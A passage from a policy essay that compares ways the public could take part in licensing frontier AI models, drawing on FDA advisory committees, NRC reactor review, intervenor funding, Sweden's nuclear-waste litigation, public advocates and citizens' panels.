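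In a 2006 study of about 40 federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses had sent more than half the comments and public interest groups about 6 percent. The number of comments can also be misleading. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet rules were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. A language model could now word each fake comment differently.

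The European Union has already tried broad consultation on AI standards. Independent experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the big developers got their own workshops with the drafters.

In the US, public comments on a proposed rule could help determine how long a simulated break-in must last. But the hospital administrator couldn't challenge the final rule in Larkfield's case, so she would have to notice the proposal and comment on it, perhaps a year before anyone had heard of the model that worries her.

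### Expert committees that meet in public

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends some difficult drug applications to committees of outside doctors, statisticians and other advisers. The company and the agency's reviewers present their evidence in public, and anyone may ask for a few minutes to speak. The members then discuss the evidence and usually vote. The FDA screens them for financial conflicts and can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets.

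The votes don't bind the FDA, but it usually follows them. Joseph Daval and colleagues found in a 2023 study that between 2010 and 2021 the agency granted approval after 97 percent of favorable votes and withheld it after 67 percent of unfavorable ones.

Even a committee that the FDA overrules can have some effect. In November 2020, ten of eleven members voted that one favorable trial was not good enough evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was unsure. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned. Medicare then limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024.

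The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members the Commission appoints, does similar work for reactors. After the AEC overrode the committee's doubts about Fermi 1 in 1956, Congress made the committee permanent by law and required it to report publicly on license applications.

The committee has found problems that intervenors would have struggled to see. NuScale's small reactor relies partly on boron in its cooling water to absorb neutrons. In 2020, when the NRC staff had almost finished reviewing the design, the committee warned that water with too little boron could collect outside the core during some accidents, then flow in and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design so that the water would mix.

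Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can also study material that the public can't. The committee's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a public letter about the NRC's plans to rewrite its licensing rules, followed several closed subcommittee sessions.

The NRC now wants to use the committee less because Executive Order 14300 required it to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) lists the main changes in the rule the agency published on November 17. The committee would no longer automatically review license renewals, of which 85 are coming up. It would need the Commission's approval to begin its own general safety studies, and its reviews would exclude physical security and off-site emergency planning. The public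 can comment until December 17, and the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. Newsroom America reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule.

The change saves little work on renewals. Gayed estimates that each review takes 87.5 hours, or about 7,400 hours for all 85, which is half the time the NRC thinks all sides spend on one average contested case. He objects more to the months of delay each review can add. The loss of the committee's power to start its own studies seems more serious, because an agency that chooses all the questions can avoid the awkward ones.

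For AI, a committee could examine Larkfield's confidential filter, question its engineers and publish a vote within weeks. Members would be hard to find because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts that can send the regulator a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. An American committee should also be able to raise an alarm without being asked.

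### Paying people to take part

A neighbor who raises a flood risk at a reactor hearing has to pay for expert help. Canada's nuclear regulator has run a fund to help people like her take part since 2011. Members of the public, Indigenous nations and other groups apply for money before a hearing, and a committee independent of the regulator's staff recommends who should get it. Nuclear companies cover the cost through their license fees.

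The money often pays for an expert's report and a short presentation, because Canadian hearings are less formal than American ones and the commissioners do most of the questioning. The fund has not made everyone trust the regulator. A panel that reviewed environmental assessment for the Canadian government reported in 2017 that participants often spoke of "regulatory capture" when they discussed the regulator.

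In California, a group that takes part in a Public Utilities Commission case can claim its costs afterward if it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision and would otherwise face significant financial hardship. The utility usually pays for the group's lawyers and experts, then recovers the money from its customers. Paying only for substantial contributions discourages weak arguments, but a group has to finance the whole case first and may get nothing.

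The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that regularly claims these payments, took part in the dispute over who should pay for the closed San Onofre reactors and accepted a settlement in 2014. Investigators then found notes from a private meeting between a Southern California Edison executive and the commission's president. The group knew the case well enough to use the notes, and it joined the calls to reopen the case. A new settlement in 2018 saved customers about $775 million.

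The NRC can't pay intervenors in either way. In 1976 it decided not to, although the Comptroller General, who rules on how agencies may spend money, had concluded that it could. Congress prohibited the payments in 1980, in the law that funds the agency, and made the ban permanent in 1992. The Comptroller General read the ban so strictly that the NRC had to stop giving intervenors free transcripts.

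Supporters of the ban can argue that taxpayers shouldn't finance opposition to projects Congress wants, and that people paid to object have little reason to stop. California's test partly addresses the second objection.

The ban applies only to proceedings that Congress funds through its annual energy and water bills. The Commerce Department gets its money from a different bill, so the ban wouldn't cover an AI office there. Congress should still authorize the payments explicitly, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1977 that the agency then regulating electricity couldn't pay intervenors without clear permission. Congress should also provide some of the money in advance, because the hospital administrator has only 60 days to hire her security tester and file a petition, and a payment after the decision would come too late.

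### Sweden's copper canisters

Sweden funded nuclear critics for 19 years, and their main technical objection reached a court. SKB, a waste company owned by the country's nuclear power companies, plans to bury 12,000 tonnes of used reactor fuel about 500 meters down in the bedrock at Forsmark. It will seal the fuel in 6,000 copper canisters and surround them with bentonite clay. The repository has to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years.

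Little oxygen should remain at that depth once SKB has closed the tunnels, and established chemistry predicts that copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water. In 1986 a researcher named Hultquist reported that copper does react with such water. He had detected hydrogen coming from copper in heated water, which suggested that the metal was corroding.

The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2022*, written by the government's scientific advisers, describes the long dispute that followed. A second group found no corrosion in 1987, but it had worked at a lower temperature. A third detected no hydrogen in a 61-day experiment. In 2009 almost 300 people attended a conference on the question. In 2014 the council brought the rival Swedish scientists together, and they still couldn't agree.

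Environmental organizations pressed the issue through the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG) in Gothenburg. According to MKG, the office employed two or three people and received its first money from the country's nuclear waste fund, Kärnavfallsfonden, in 2005. The fund still lists support for non-profit organizations among the costs it covers. These groups also had an easier route into court than American ones because they didn't have to find a member who lived near the site. An environmental group can appeal a permit if it has operated in Sweden for three years and has at least 100 members or other public support, according to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste.

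SKB applied in March 2011. The radiation safety regulator and a land and environment court reviewed the application under separate laws. Both could only advise the government, because lawmakers wanted politicians to answer for decisions of this kind, according to the Supreme Administrative Court of Sweden (2023).

The court held its main hearing in autumn 2017. MKG's director recalls in *The status of and problems with the planned Swedish repository* (Swahn 2022) that researchers from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm strongly challenged SKB's evidence on copper. The regulator said SKB could deal with the issue after the government had decided. Leaks to the press then revealed that one of the regulator's own corrosion experts opposed approval.

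On January 23, 2018, the regulator recommended that the government grant the license. The court accepted the site, the rock and the clay, but not the evidence about the canisters. Its concerns included several kinds of corrosion, damage from hydrogen and the effects of radiation (Land and Environment Court, Nacka District Court, 2018). In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, the company's managing director conceded that it had not fully answered the court's questions.

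Swahn describes the court's opinion as a recommendation to reject the project. The Supreme Administrative Court of Sweden later described the opinion as finding the project permissible if SKB supplied data showing that the repository would be safe in the long term despite the uncertainty about copper. Under either reading, SKB had to produce more evidence.

SKB did so in April 2019. That year it also retrieved two packages of copper and clay that had spent about 20 years in its underground laboratory. Swahn says SKB did this secretly and probably disclosed it by mistake. MKG pressed for the results, which SKB published in October 2020. Swahn complains that the published results left out details from the hottest part of the copper tubes. The regulator checked the work and did not change its mind. It thought the clay and rock would keep the repository safe even if the copper performed worse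 than SKB expected.

In December 2021 the government's scientific advisers asked it to tie any approval to further research on the canisters. The Green Party had just left the government, and its environment minister had been reluctant to approve the project. His Social Democratic successor announced the approval on January 27, 2022. The Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) justifies the approval on the grounds that the three barriers together were safe and that the regulator would review each stage of the work. The government also required SKB to meet environmental groups every year. In MKG's *The Swedish Government disregards the opinion of the Environmental Court*, the groups called SKB's new material a "rehash" and the decision irresponsible.

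They challenged the approval and lost in May 2023. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court found that the law left the government considerable discretion and that no practical alternative existed. It noted that the scientific objections had led to new analyses, which had not changed the conclusion about safety. In October 2024 the land and environment court granted the permit, as World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository* reports.

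MKG had lost its funding by then. Swahn says the regulator cut MKG's 2022 grant below its 2005 level and gave the money to a pro-nuclear group. The government elected in 2022 ended the support altogether. MKG closed its office and now relies on volunteers.

The funded groups didn't discover the corrosion problem, and the university researchers might have reached the court without them. But the groups followed one technical question for more than a decade, and the court asked for evidence that the regulator had been willing to receive later. The groups couldn't prevent the approval, because the government was free to accept SKB's answer. It may take decades to find out who was right about copper corrosion.

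An AI group would need steady funding even more than MKG did, since it would face a new model every few months, while SKB's basic design stayed the same. License fees should fund the group for several years at a time, and someone other than the regulator should award the money so that the group doesn't depend on the agency whose judgment it disputes.

### A public advocate

Congress could instead pay a permanent office to argue against weak applications. Most American states already have a similar office that represents utility customers. Its lawyers and economists can usually take part in any case about electricity prices, so objections don't depend on a customer having the time and money to raise them. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed utilities somewhat lower profits in states with such an advocate. Safety is harder to compare than prices,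 and no similar study seems to exist for nuclear licensing. Mitchell Rogovin proposed an office of public counsel for the NRC after Three Mile Island, but Congress never created it.

An advocate's independence can be fragile. New Jersey set up a Department of the Public Advocate in 1974, abolished it in 1994, restored it about a decade later and abolished it again in 2010. After the second abolition, the lawyers who handled utility rates continued their work in a separate office.

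In AI licensing, an advocate could employ its own model testers and get them security clearance before any dispute began. Contesting 20 applications a year would cost around $12 million, based on the NRC's estimate of a petitioner's costs in an average case.

The advocate would still have to decide what the people at risk want. The hospital administrator may want a model delayed, while a patient in her hospital hopes it will speed up research on his disease. Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the advocate to testing the safety evidence and leaving the developer to argue for the benefits.

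### Citizens' panels

The organizer of a citizens' panel chooses ordinary people who reflect the wider population, gives them information and asks for their judgment. AI companies and governments have tried several versions, some closer to a survey.

| Who ran it | Who took part | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained an experimental model on their principles and later added one principle to those for Claude |
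| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | They published the results, apparently without linking them to a specific change in a model |
| Belgium's government, 2024 | 60 residents | The panel gave its recommendations to ministers |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, 2024 | About 450 residents | Parliament passed a law against online fraud that included duties for advertising platforms |
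| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave |

In the Anthropic project, participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on them showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The principle Anthropic later adopted concerned respect for disability rights.

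Taiwan's panel discussed deceptive online content, including fraudulent advertisements that impersonated well-known people. The ministry recruited participants by texting 200,000 randomly chosen numbers. The law followed within months, but the panel was not the only reason for it, because officials were already under pressure to act against fraud.

The companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use, and they didn't ask the participants whether to release a particular model. A licensing office could ask a panel how small the chance of a catastrophe should be before a model's benefits justify the risk. The Belgian panel met over three weekends, so the office could avoid delaying each release by consulting a panel while writing a general standard. But a panel would be unlikely to notice that Larkfield had stopped its break-in tests after one hour unless an expert pointed it out.

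### The five alternatives and the contested hearing

The comparison below assumes the AI office copies the NRC's 2026 schedule for contested hearings. The ratings are rough and depend on how Congress writes the law.

| Form | Speed | Expertise participants need | Access to secrets | Independence from the regulator | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested hearing | About nine months to a first decision | High | Named people under a protective order | High for intervenors; the judges work for the agency but not its reviewers | High: the judges must rule, and some losers can go to court |
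| Comment on standards | Often six months or more for a rule, with no wait for each license | Low to comment, higher to persuade | None | High for commenters, but the agency judges the comments | Moderate: the agency must answer significant points |
| Expert committee | Weeks or months | High, but the members supply it | Good, in closed sessions | Moderate if the agency picks the members and questions | Moderate: the advice is public but not binding |
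| Paid participation | The same as the proceeding it supports | High, but the money can buy it | The same as for other parties | Low if the regulator controls the money | The same formal power, with a better chance of using it |
| Public advocate | The same as a contested hearing | High, but permanent staff supply it | Good, with security clearance | High only if the law protects its budget and leadership | High before the agency, uncertain in court |
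| Citizens' panel | Weeks or months | Low, if experts brief the members | Usually none | Depends on who runs it and chooses the questions | Low, unless the law requires a response |
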